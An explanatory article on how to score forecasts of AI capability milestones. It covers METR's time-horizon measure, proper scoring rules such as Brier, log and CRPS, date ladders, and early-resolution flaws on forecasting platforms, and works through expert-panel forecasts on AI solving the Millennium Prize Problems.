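# Scoring forecasts of AI capability milestones that give both a size and a date

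## What a forecast of size and date says, and how forecasts are scored

A milestone forecast is a prediction that some capability will reach a stated size by a stated date. For example, "AI will complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028" gives a size of eight hours of work and a date of 2028. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites make many such forecasts about AI, often with a probability, and they disagree, so people score the forecasts to find out whose to trust. A score is a number calculated from the forecast and what happened. Scorers can fix the date and compare sizes, fix the size and compare dates, or compare the whole path of size over time. The choice matters because two reasonable scores can rank the same forecasters in opposite order.

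An old joke among economists is that you should never put a number and a date in the same sentence. The earliest use in Barry Popik's *Never put a number and a date in the same sentence*, a collection of dated examples, is from August 1988. Michael Dukakis, then running for US president, credited the advice to the former British prime minister Harold Wilson and declined to publish a detailed spending plan. It is uncertain when Wilson said it, or whether he was the first. In a later example from 2017, the bank economist Robert Dye explained that someone who predicts 2.5% GDP growth without saying when will probably be right at some point. Robert Behn, writing on government accountability in 2001, told of a governor who gave department heads the same advice, since nobody could hold them to a result and deadline they had never promised.

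A forecast can be clearly tested only if it gives both a size and a date. "AI will complete eight-hour tasks" has no date, so critics can say only that it hasn't happened yet. "AI will be much better at software by 2028" has a date but no size, so almost any improvement by then will pass for "much better". Leaving out either one protects the forecaster from being proved wrong, so anyone who wants to learn from forecasts should ask for both.

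### The parts of a milestone forecast

A checkable milestone forecast has five parts: a measure, a threshold on that measure, a date, a resolution rule set in advance for deciding the outcome, and a probability. The sentence about eight-hour tasks has a threshold and a date, though the date is ambiguous because "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year.

The natural measure for such a forecast is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks METR takes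 the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The original paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

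The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI runs. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of an employee's ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and its human baseline is a newcomer without context. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

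Most of the difficulty lies in the resolution rule. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. An eight-hour milestone, or 480 minutes, falls well inside that interval, so whether the model reached it depends on whether the rule uses the central estimate or one end of the range. The rule also has to choose between a model's release date and the day its score came out. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it warns readers against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. As of its May 2026 update, the list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so METR's published record can lag behind the true one.

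In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a dated forecast of AI milestones but ended up auditing the measurements. According to Costa, a benchmark score can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on the benchmark's version, the prompting set-up, the computing budget, the judge and the date of the test. A dated forecast is therefore a claim about one particular version of a measure, and a threshold such as "eight hours" is incomplete until the forecaster names that version.

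A forecast also needs a probability. A bare "yes, by 2028" is either right or wrong, so a lucky guess looks the same as an informed forecast. If the forecaster says 70% instead, scorers can average the results over many questions.

### One surface, two cuts

C(s) is the score of the newest model at date s. The capability record M(t) is the highest value of C at any date up to t. A new model that scores below the record doesn't change it, so the record never falls.

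A forecaster with a view about the record at every date has, in effect, a forecast surface:

G(x, t) = P(M(t) ≥ x)

A forecast of size and date gives the probability, for every threshold x and every date t, that the record has reached x by t. It can be drawn as a map with thresholds up the side, dates along the bottom and a probability at each point. The probability never rises as thresholds get harder and never falls as dates get later.

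Now let T(x) be the first date at which the record reaches x. Then

M(t) ≥ x exactly when T(x) ≤ t.

If the record first reached x on or before t, then the highest value up to t is at least x. Conversely, if the highest value up to t is at least x, then some model scored x or more on or before t, so the record first reached x no later than t. Probability theorists use this equivalence for random processes of all kinds. Hartich and Godec (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of ergodic Markov processes from first passage times*, use it to get the distribution of a process's maximum up to a fixed time from the distribution of the time at which the process first hits a fixed level. *Extreme values and the level-crossing problem* (2014) gives the same fact in negated form, that the maximum is still below a level exactly when the process has not crossed it.

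It follows that G(x, t) is also P(T(x) ≤ t). G gives a forecast of size when the date is fixed and the threshold varies, and a forecast of date when the threshold is fixed and the date varies. The forecast for a yes-or-no question about a fixed threshold and date is a single value of G. Someone who gives 60% to the record being eight hours or more at the end of 2027 must also give 60% to eight hours arriving by the end of 2027. If the two answers differ, at least one doesn't reflect what that person believes.

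A forecast of size at a fixed date and a forecast of when a fixed size will be reached do not determine each other. The full distribution of size at the end of 2027 gives only one point on each threshold's date distribution: the chance of reaching the threshold by then. It does not show whether the threshold is more likely to be reached in March or in November. One forecaster can therefore score better than another on size but worse on date, even though each forecaster's two forecasts come from the same beliefs.

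A forecast that gives a size but no date specifies only the value that G(x, t) approaches as t grows without limit. That value is close to 100% for anyone who expects progress to continue.

### Where the identity breaks

The identity requires a quantity that never goes down, and revenue can fall. Suppose a company's monthly AI revenue reaches $2 billion in June and slips to $1.8 billion by December. The question "Will it reach $2 billion by December?" resolves yes, but "Will it be at least $2 billion in December?" resolves no. The probability of having reached a level by a date is at least as large as the probability of being at or above it on that date, and the difference is the probability that the quantity reaches the level but is below it on the date. Asking about the highest monthly revenue so far would restore the identity, if that is what the person asking cares about.

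A model's benchmark score can also change when someone measures it again. In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, the record now passed three hours more than four months earlier. On the old suite, the first model past three hours was Claude Opus 4.5, which joined METR's list in December 2025. On the new suite, among the models that METR measured again, it was GPT-5, which had joined in August.

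Measured from 2023 on, the horizon's doubling time also changed, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one. Costa linked the two versions through seven models scored on both and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new. With only seven models, that ratio is quite uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

By contrast, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to carry through the uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are compatible because errors in the human times mostly shift the whole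 curve up or down, whereas a change of tasks can change its slope. Even so, a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at three doublings a year moves the date of any threshold by almost five months.

Sometimes a forecast falls outside the range that a benchmark can measure reliably. METR describes readings above 16 hours on its 228-task suite as unreliable, so a forecast of a 24-hour horizon on that suite would have no trustworthy outcome. METR has been working on evaluations that can measure stronger models, but unless the resolution rule covers later suites, it is unclear whether a reading on one would settle a question written for this suite. The problem is worse for the general-knowledge test MMLU, because its successor, MMLU-Pro, has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. A threshold of 90% on one has no obvious counterpart on the other.

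A simple fix is for the rule to count the first published reading on a named version, regardless of later corrections. The record then cannot fall, and the identity holds again. However, any mistake in the first reading also stands, and METR corrected a mistake in its own calculations in March 2026.

### Proper scoring rules

Once there is an outcome, a scoring rule turns the forecast F and the outcome y into a number S(F, y). Statisticians mostly set this up as a penalty, so that lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters who believe that the outcome Y follows a distribution G cannot expect to do better by reporting something else:

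E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y follows G.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters score worse on average whenever they report something other than what they believe. This definition comes from *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of scoringrules, a software library for scoring forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question the simplest proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. To see that honesty pays, take a forecaster who believes that the chance of yes is 70% and who is free to report any p. The expected score is

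0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. For a belief of 70%, the second term is 0.21, so reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

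It is easy to invent a scoring rule that rewards people for forecasting something other than what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with higher being better. Under this rule, if the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 1/6, about 17%, has an expected score of 0.72. A forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.80, and a forecast of 0% has the highest, 0.83, so forecasters do best by giving the unlikely outcome no chance at all.

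The same flaw can reverse a ranking of date forecasts. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products, each of which fails after a time made up of three random parts. One forecaster, Hannah, knew the first two parts and the correct distribution of the third. Another, Penny, knew the same two parts but believed the third would last half as long on average as it does. Under an improper "linear" score, which is the forecast density at the outcome with a minus sign, so lower is better, Penny came out ahead, at −0.670 against Hannah's −0.502. Penny's wrong distribution was narrow and tall, and its high density near the most likely times outweighed its low density at other times. Hannah came out ahead under two proper scores.

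One of those is the log score. On a yes-or-no question it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For a quantity such as hours or months it is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The log score penalizes confident errors heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the penalty by about 0.009 if the event happens and raises it by 2.3 if it does not, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Metaculus reverses the sign so that higher is better, and it avoids infinities by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The log score is also local, meaning that only the density at the actual outcome counts, so probability placed just beside the outcome gets no more credit than probability placed far away.

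Hannah also won on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), under which distance does count:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no larger than x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is in fact no larger than x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x the expression inside the integral is a Brier score, and the CRPS adds these up over all thresholds. A coarse version shows the effect. Sort the horizon into three bins (under 4 hours, 4 to 8, over 8) and suppose the outcome is over 8. One person was certain of the lowest bin and another of the middle one. Brier scores computed bin by bin give both a total of 2. On cumulative probabilities, as in the CRPS, the person who was certain of the lowest bin still gets 2 but the other gets 1, for having been closer. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.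 (For a forecaster who offers only a range there is the interval score, the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss.)

The CRPS of both the size forecast and the date forecast can be computed from the forecast surface G. The error at each point (x, t) is the squared gap between G(x, t) and the outcome, which is 1 if the record had reached x by t and 0 if it had not. Adding up these errors over thresholds at a fixed date gives the CRPS of the size forecast. Adding them up over dates at a fixed threshold gives the CRPS of the date forecast, provided the milestone has happened. If it is still pending at the time of scoring, the date is right-censored and the sum has to stop at the scoring date. The size score is in hours and the date score is in months, with no fixed rate for converting between them.

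Propriety alone doesn't determine which proper score to use, and the choice matters because the ranking of competing forecasters generally depends on the rule, according to the scoringrules documentation. A proper score also favors the honest forecast only on average, so an overconfident forecast can score better on a single question. Suppose the right probability is 80%. On Metaculus' version of the log score, a forecast of 80% gains 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no, while a forecast of 90% gains 85 or loses 232. The 90% forecast scores better four times in five, but its average is 22 points, against 28 for the 80% forecast.

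### Two forecasters, A and B

An invented example makes it possible to compare the scores on equal terms. The measure is METR's 50% time horizon. The record starts at 2 hours, close to where o3 stood, and its base-2 logarithm grows at a constant R doublings a year, so that after t years

M(t) = 2 × 2^(R t) hours.

Real records move in steps as new models are released, but a smooth curve keeps the arithmetic simple. A believes that R follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, while B believes the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. So A expects a doubling about every four months and B about every eight. Both are plausible. On METR's new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or 2.8 doublings a year, which is near A's mean. METR's doubling time for the trend since 2019 is 196 days, or 1.9 doublings a year, which is within one standard deviation of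 B's mean.

A constant rate on a logarithmic scale seems a fair assumption for the example, which stays above 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2 to 30 minute range, the relation is close to a straight line.

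For thresholds above 2 hours the surface has a simple formula. The record reaches x by t exactly when R is at least log₂(x/2)/t, so

G(x, t) = Φ((μ − log₂(x/2)/t) / σ),

where μ and σ are the forecaster's mean and standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each forecaster also leaves a chance of about 0.1% that R is negative. In that case the record stays at 2 hours and no higher threshold is ever reached.

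| Record is at least | by 6 months | by 12 months | by 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | A 84%, B 16% | A 98%, B 84% | A 99%, B 98% |
| 8 hours | A 16%, B under 0.1% | A 84%, B 16% | A 98%, B 84% |
| 16 hours | A 0.1%, B under 0.1% | A 50%, B 0.1% | A 93%, B 50% |

Each column gives part of a size forecast, and each row gives part of a date forecast. A's median size at 12 months is 16 hours, and B's is 5.7 hours. A's median date for the record to reach 8 hours is 8 months, and B's is 16 months.

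After 12 months the record is 9 hours. It doubled 2.17 times during the year, so at a steady pace it passed 8 hours at about 11 months. Progress was 0.83 of A's standard deviations slower than A predicted, and 1.34 of B's standard deviations faster than B predicted.

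## The case for yes-or-no questions with a fixed threshold and date

The simplest way to compare A and B is to ask both, before the year starts, whether the record will be at least 8 hours within 12 months. A answers 84% and B answers 16%. The record ends the year at 9 hours, so the answer is yes. The Brier scores are 0.16² ≈ 0.026 for A and 0.84² ≈ 0.71 for B, so A scores much better.

Anyone can answer a yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold and date, because the answer is a single probability and requires no statistics. Forecasting a size takes more work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which experts forecast AI's progress and effects. To estimate a full distribution, LEAP's researchers collect three percentiles from each panelist and fit a curve through them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal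 Expert AI Panel*, warn that the results might be less reliable below the 25th percentile and above the 75th. Someone who cares about an extreme threshold can avoid relying on the fitted curve by asking directly for the probability of reaching it.

A good rule also makes the outcome easy to settle. *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, had a deadline of June 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each. No AI had solved one by the deadline, and the market resolved No on 1 July. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, put the same question to forecasters on Metaculus. The median forecast from 73 of them was 1%, for a Brier score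 of 0.0001. Tournaments and markets already use questions like these, so anyone with a new one can put it to people whose track records are public.

Brier scores are hard to read because their units are squared probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score. An average of 0.086 becomes 70.6%, the index someone would get by always giving 70.6% to events that happen and 29.4% to events that don't. The index is not strictly proper on a single question, although the paper calls it strictly proper. On one question it equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome, and this naive scoring rule rewards people for exaggerating. The index is therefore useful for describing an average over many questions, but it is a bad way to pay people for individual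 answers.

The best argument for yes-or-no questions is that many decisions depend on one threshold. Suppose a company will need stronger security if the record reaches 8 hours within the year. Preparing costs a fraction c of what the company would lose if the record reached 8 hours and it was unprepared, so preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the milestone is above c. If c is 30%, a company that trusts A prepares, while one that trusts B does not and takes the loss. Neither company needs to know how likely the record is to reach 16 hours, or in which month it will reach 8.

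This also gives the Brier score a practical meaning. Count the loss from being unprepared as 1, and let the forecast be p. If the milestone happens, every company with c above p has failed to prepare and loses 1 instead of c. If it doesn't happen, every company with c below p has wasted c. Averaging the avoidable loss over all values of c between 0 and 1 gives

milestone happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

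milestone does not happen: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

If companies' costs are spread evenly between nothing and the full loss, the Brier score is twice the average amount they lose by relying on the forecast.

### How the threshold picks the winner

If the question had been about 10 hours instead of 8, A would have said 75% and B 5%, the answer would have been no, and B would have scored better. The table gives the scores for four thresholds, all for the same 12 months and the same record of 9 hours.

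| Threshold | A's forecast | B's forecast | Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98% | 84% | yes | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 8 hours | 84% | 16% | yes | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| 10 hours | 75% | 5% | no | 0.56 | 0.003 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.1% | no | 0.25 | about 0 |

A expects faster progress than B, and so gives a higher probability to passing every threshold above 2 hours. Under any strictly proper score, a higher probability scores better when the answer is yes and worse when it is no. A therefore beats B on thresholds above 2 hours and up to 9 hours, where the answer is yes, and loses on thresholds above 9 hours, where it is no. By choosing the threshold, the person who wrote the question unknowingly determined which forecaster would score better.

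Many questions with varied thresholds would reduce this problem, though perhaps less than one might hope. Questions about AI milestones mostly depend on the same trend, so one year of fast progress can resolve many of them yes at once. If most thresholds are far above the trend, cautious forecasters will score well until such a year comes.

Near misses and wild misses also get the same score. A's 84% on the 8-hour question would have received a penalty of 0.71 whether the record had ended at 7.9 hours or at 2.1 hours, after a year of almost no progress, even though A's view of the trend would have been nearly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second. Close to the threshold, the answer may depend on measurement error, as it would for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 8-hour question.

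### Date ladders

Asking the same yes-or-no question for several successive dates gives more information than asking it for one. Such a series is a date ladder. A and B's forecasts for 8 hours at 6, 12 and 24 months form a three-date ladder.

A forecaster who gives a lower probability for a later deadline is certain to score worse than necessary. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that an event happens by 2030 and a 30% chance that it happens by 2035. Replacing both answers with 35% lowers the total Brier score from 0.85 to 0.845 if the event happens by 2030, from 0.65 to 0.545 if it happens between the two dates, and from 0.25 to 0.245 if it happens later or never. In a market with those prices, a trader could buy Yes on 2035 for 30 cents and No on 2030 for 60 cents and be sure of a profit, because at least one of the two would pay a dollar.

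Manifold has had a series of yes-or-no markets on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, each with a different deadline. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was at 31% in July 2025. The 2035 version was at 50% in February 2026, and the 2050 version was at 84% in October 2025. The probabilities rise with later deadlines, as they should, but the prices come from different months and different traders, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to when people expected a solution.

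With enough rungs, a ladder turns into a forecast of the date. Let oᵢ be 1 if the milestone has happened by date tᵢ and 0 if it has not, and multiply each Brier score by the gap Δt between rungs. As the gaps shrink,

Σ (G(x, tᵢ) − oᵢ)² Δt → ∫ (G(x, t) − 1{T(x) ≤ t})² dt,

which is the CRPS of the date forecast, over whatever period the ladder covers. For A and B, a ladder on 8 hours with a rung every three months for two years gives totals of 1.4 months for A and 3.8 for B. (All the rungs after month 11 are already yes.) With ever finer rungs the totals settle at about 1.8 and 3.3 months. The three-month ladder flatters A because it has no rung between 9 and 12 months. By month 11 A was about 80% sure that the milestone had already happened, and nobody charged A for it.

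Multiplying by Δt is easy to forget. LEAP's ladder on the Millennium Prize Problems has rungs at 2027, 2030 and 2040, and a plain average of the three Brier scores omits this step, so it gives the three years after 2027 as much weight as the ten years after 2030. The average is still proper, but the spacing of the rungs determines how much errors in each period count. The rungs are also not independent evidence, because a single early event resolves them all to yes.

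### Questions that can end early

A milestone question can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. This is a problem on sites where people update their forecasts and the score is an average over time.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed how bad the trouble could be on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the time that the question was open, so if a question ended early, the few days before it ended counted as the whole question. In their example an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question stays open for the rest of the year before resolving No. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. The expected score is

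0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

and it is lowest at p = 74%. Someone who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%. If the event happens, the two weeks are the entire question and a high number pays off in full. If it doesn't, they are two weeks out of 52 and the exaggeration costs very little.

For a belief q and a first period that is a fraction w of the full time, the best report is q/(q + (1 − q)w). When the period is one day of a two-year question, someone who believes 1% should report 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this case, which appears to be an arithmetic slip, but 88% is bad enough.)

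It is less clear how much this affected real forecasts. Their example is a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The consensus probability was too high at first, but they don't think forecasters did this deliberately, and one question can't show much. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the US government tournament in which it first competed, but the other participants had voted not to fix it. Its in-house platform for professional forecasters uses a proper rule.

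The solution is to set each day's weight in advance. If a question resolves after two weeks of a planned year, its score should count for 2/52 of a question. In the example, both terms of the expected score are then multiplied by 2/52, so the best report is 10% again. Metaculus does this by scoring everyone zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close, and including those zeros in the average. It also calculates "spot" scores, which avoid the problem by using only the forecast standing at one specified time.

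The fix also shrinks the scores on AI milestones that are reached early. If a forecaster holds 90% on a five-year question that resolves Yes after one year, Metaculus gives them 85 points a day for that year and zero for the other four, an average of 17. Losses for forecasters who thought the milestone unlikely shrink in the same proportion. So when AI progress is faster than expected, the questions that show it have the smallest effect on the rankings.

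Forecasters can also tire of waiting, and no scoring rule fixes that. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who wrote that a Yes resolution would bring a lot of points, while a No resolution could come only in about five years, when the points wouldn't matter. Scoring people by their average also encourages them to skip hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 makes it worse, in expectation, by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, and many of the most useful questions about AI are in that range. According to Murphy and colleagues, answering a question in LEAP never reduces a panelist's chance of winning a prize.

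### The Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP's questions about the Millennium Prize Problems show how much a score can depend on the resolution rule. In 2025 the expert panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

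Two of the problems were then solved within three months. On 8 September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians had found that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and the proof had passed a check in the formal language Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

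If all three rungs resolve Yes, the median expert's Brier scores are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. They total 1.61, compared with 0.75 for someone who answered 50% every time. One surprise caused all three scores, so it would be wrong to count them as three separate mistakes. Events given a 10% chance should also happen one time in ten, so a single ladder can't show whether the experts' 10% was too low.

The rungs are also not certain to resolve Yes. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper and a superforecaster (someone with a record of very accurate forecasts). On Mayland's reading, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, not when a newspaper reports it or the solver announces it. For an AI to count as "substantially assisting", a panel of five mathematicians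 in the field would have to agree that its part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without the AI.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If Clay then decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, a special committee examines it. Mayland worked out in advance that a Yes for 2027 would need a solution published before the end of 2025. He gave Yes a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The largest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. A solution did arrive at about that time, but from another company.

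On this reading, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve No, even though an AI-assisted proof exists. The two-year wait begins with publication, and for the Riemann hypothesis MoveTheNeedle.news found 17 million lines of code but no paper. The 2030 question is uncertain. A qualifying publication would have to appear by the end of 2028, and Clay would then have to finish its evaluation before the deadline. In the only earlier case, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Clay did not announce the prize until 2010.

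Clay could move faster. Its rules let it relax the conditions for a qualifying publication when experts advise that a solution is probably correct, and it can change the rules themselves, but it shows no sign of doing either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), posted on 4 December, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that the principles behind the rules remain valid and that there is still value in an "unhurried" evaluation. Clay may also award no prize if it can't settle who deserves the credit, which could matter for a proof that a person and an AI found together. In that case, LEAP might still rule Yes if it only requires Clay to accept the solution, but it would rule No if it requires the prize money to be awarded.

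The table gives the total Brier score for the median expert and for Mayland under three rulings.

| Ruling for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Median expert (10%, 20%, 60%) | Mayland (2%, 40%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.61 | 0.96 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 1.36 |
| No, Yes, Yes | 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.81 | 0.00 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 |
| No, No, Yes | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21 | 0.00 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 |

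The mathematics is the same in every row, yet the median expert's total changes almost eightfold. If Clay takes until the 2030s, the experts who underestimated AI will have a respectable score, and Mayland will have almost no advantage over them. His close reading of the rules helps him very little on the 2027 rung, 0.0004 against 0.01. If LEAP ruled that the proof alone was enough, his penalty would be 0.15 larger than the median expert's. As he told Reynolds, a poorly defined question can leave "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

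The Navier-Stokes result raises a different wording problem. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, a reference page, explains that OpenAI's construction adds a smooth external force to the fluid, which the official problem description allows. According to Scientific American, the problem as written is solved, but many experts have in mind a version without such a force, and some of them may call the proof a loophole. Clay's rules refer to the official description, which favors OpenAI, but only Clay can decide whether a solution satisfies that description. MathWorld now lists two statuses for each problem. In late November, it listed the Riemann hypothesis as "solved" mathematically and "active" at Clay, so a yes-or-no question about a problem like this could be answered either way unless it specifies which status counts.

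Stricter wording can lead forecasters to expect a milestone much later. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working on its own and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. It asks for a date, but the forecast also gives a probability for the yes-or-no question of whether this will happen before 2030. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 39% chance of a solution before 2030 and a median date of December 2033. By June 2026, the figures were 26.5% and December 2035. Only 14 people had forecast by the first date and 17 by the second, so the shift may not mean much. The question was still open in June 2026 and can stay open until 2070.

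Neither of the 2026 proofs clearly meets this question's conditions. The Riemann proof had no paper or journal article when MoveTheNeedle.news reported on it, and Alpöge says he guided the search himself. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. If people also guide later proofs, this question could stay open for years after AI has helped solve several of the problems and LEAP's question has resolved Yes.

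Other wordings don't tie the milestone to a date, or they add conditions that have little to do with capability. The answer to isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* could be yes however long AI took, as long as mathematicians took longer. In November 2025 the 230 forecasters on that question gave 38%. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* requires only agreement among experts, not a journal publication or a prize, so it can be settled much sooner than LEAP's question. But it names one team, so a trader who correctly predicted that AI would solve Navier-Stokes in 2026, and bet on that team to do it, gets nothing because the proof came from OpenAI.

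## The case for forecasting the size at a fixed date

A question about the size of the record on a fixed date resolves on that date, while a question about when a milestone will happen can stay open for decades. Someone who asks forecasters every January to predict the record at the end of December will have an outcome for every forecast each year, with no pending questions to leave out or early resolutions to reweight. Several surveys of AI benchmark forecasts have used this form.

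The answer also shows how far off each forecaster was. The record after 12 months was 9 hours, so A's median of 16 hours was 7 hours too high, and B's median of 5.7 hours was 3.3 hours too low. One size question also covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold can't decide which forecaster wins.

The scores below use the base-2 logarithm of hours, so a difference of 1 is one doubling. The 9-hour record is 3.17 on this scale. A's forecast is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and B's is a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

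### Scoring percentiles and ranges

Forecasters often give a few percentiles and not a full distribution. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores one percentile at a time. If x is the forecast for the percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th) and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − x) if the outcome is above x,

(1 − τ) × (x − y) if it is not.

For a 90th percentile, a forecast that turns out too low is penalized nine times as much per doubling as one that turns out too high. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true percentile. Raising the forecast x slightly adds (1 − τ) per unit to the penalty when the outcome falls below x and subtracts τ per unit when it falls above. These effects cancel on average when the probability of an outcome below x is τ, which is the definition of the percentile.

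An 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the interval score for a range from l to u as

(u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u,

where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so the score is the width plus 10 for every doubling by which the outcome falls outside. It equals the two quantile losses added together and multiplied by 2/α. (Taggart and colleagues skip the multiplication, so their interval scores for an 80% range are a tenth of the usual size.)

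| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 6.6 to 39 hours | 3.6 to 8.8 hours |
| Width in doublings | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Penalty for missing | 0 | 0.29 |
| Interval score | 2.56 | 1.57 |

B scored better even though A's range contained the outcome and B's didn't. Any range will contain the outcome if it is wide enough, as "between 1 and 1,000 hours" would have, so the score penalizes width. A's range covers almost a sixfold difference in the record. B's range is half as wide on the logarithmic scale and missed by only 0.03 doublings, or about 11 minutes of task length.

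B would have lost its advantage if the record had reached about 9.6 hours. At 12 hours, B would have scored 5.7, worse than A's unchanged 2.56. One miss doesn't show that B was overconfident, since well-calibrated 80% ranges should miss one time in five.

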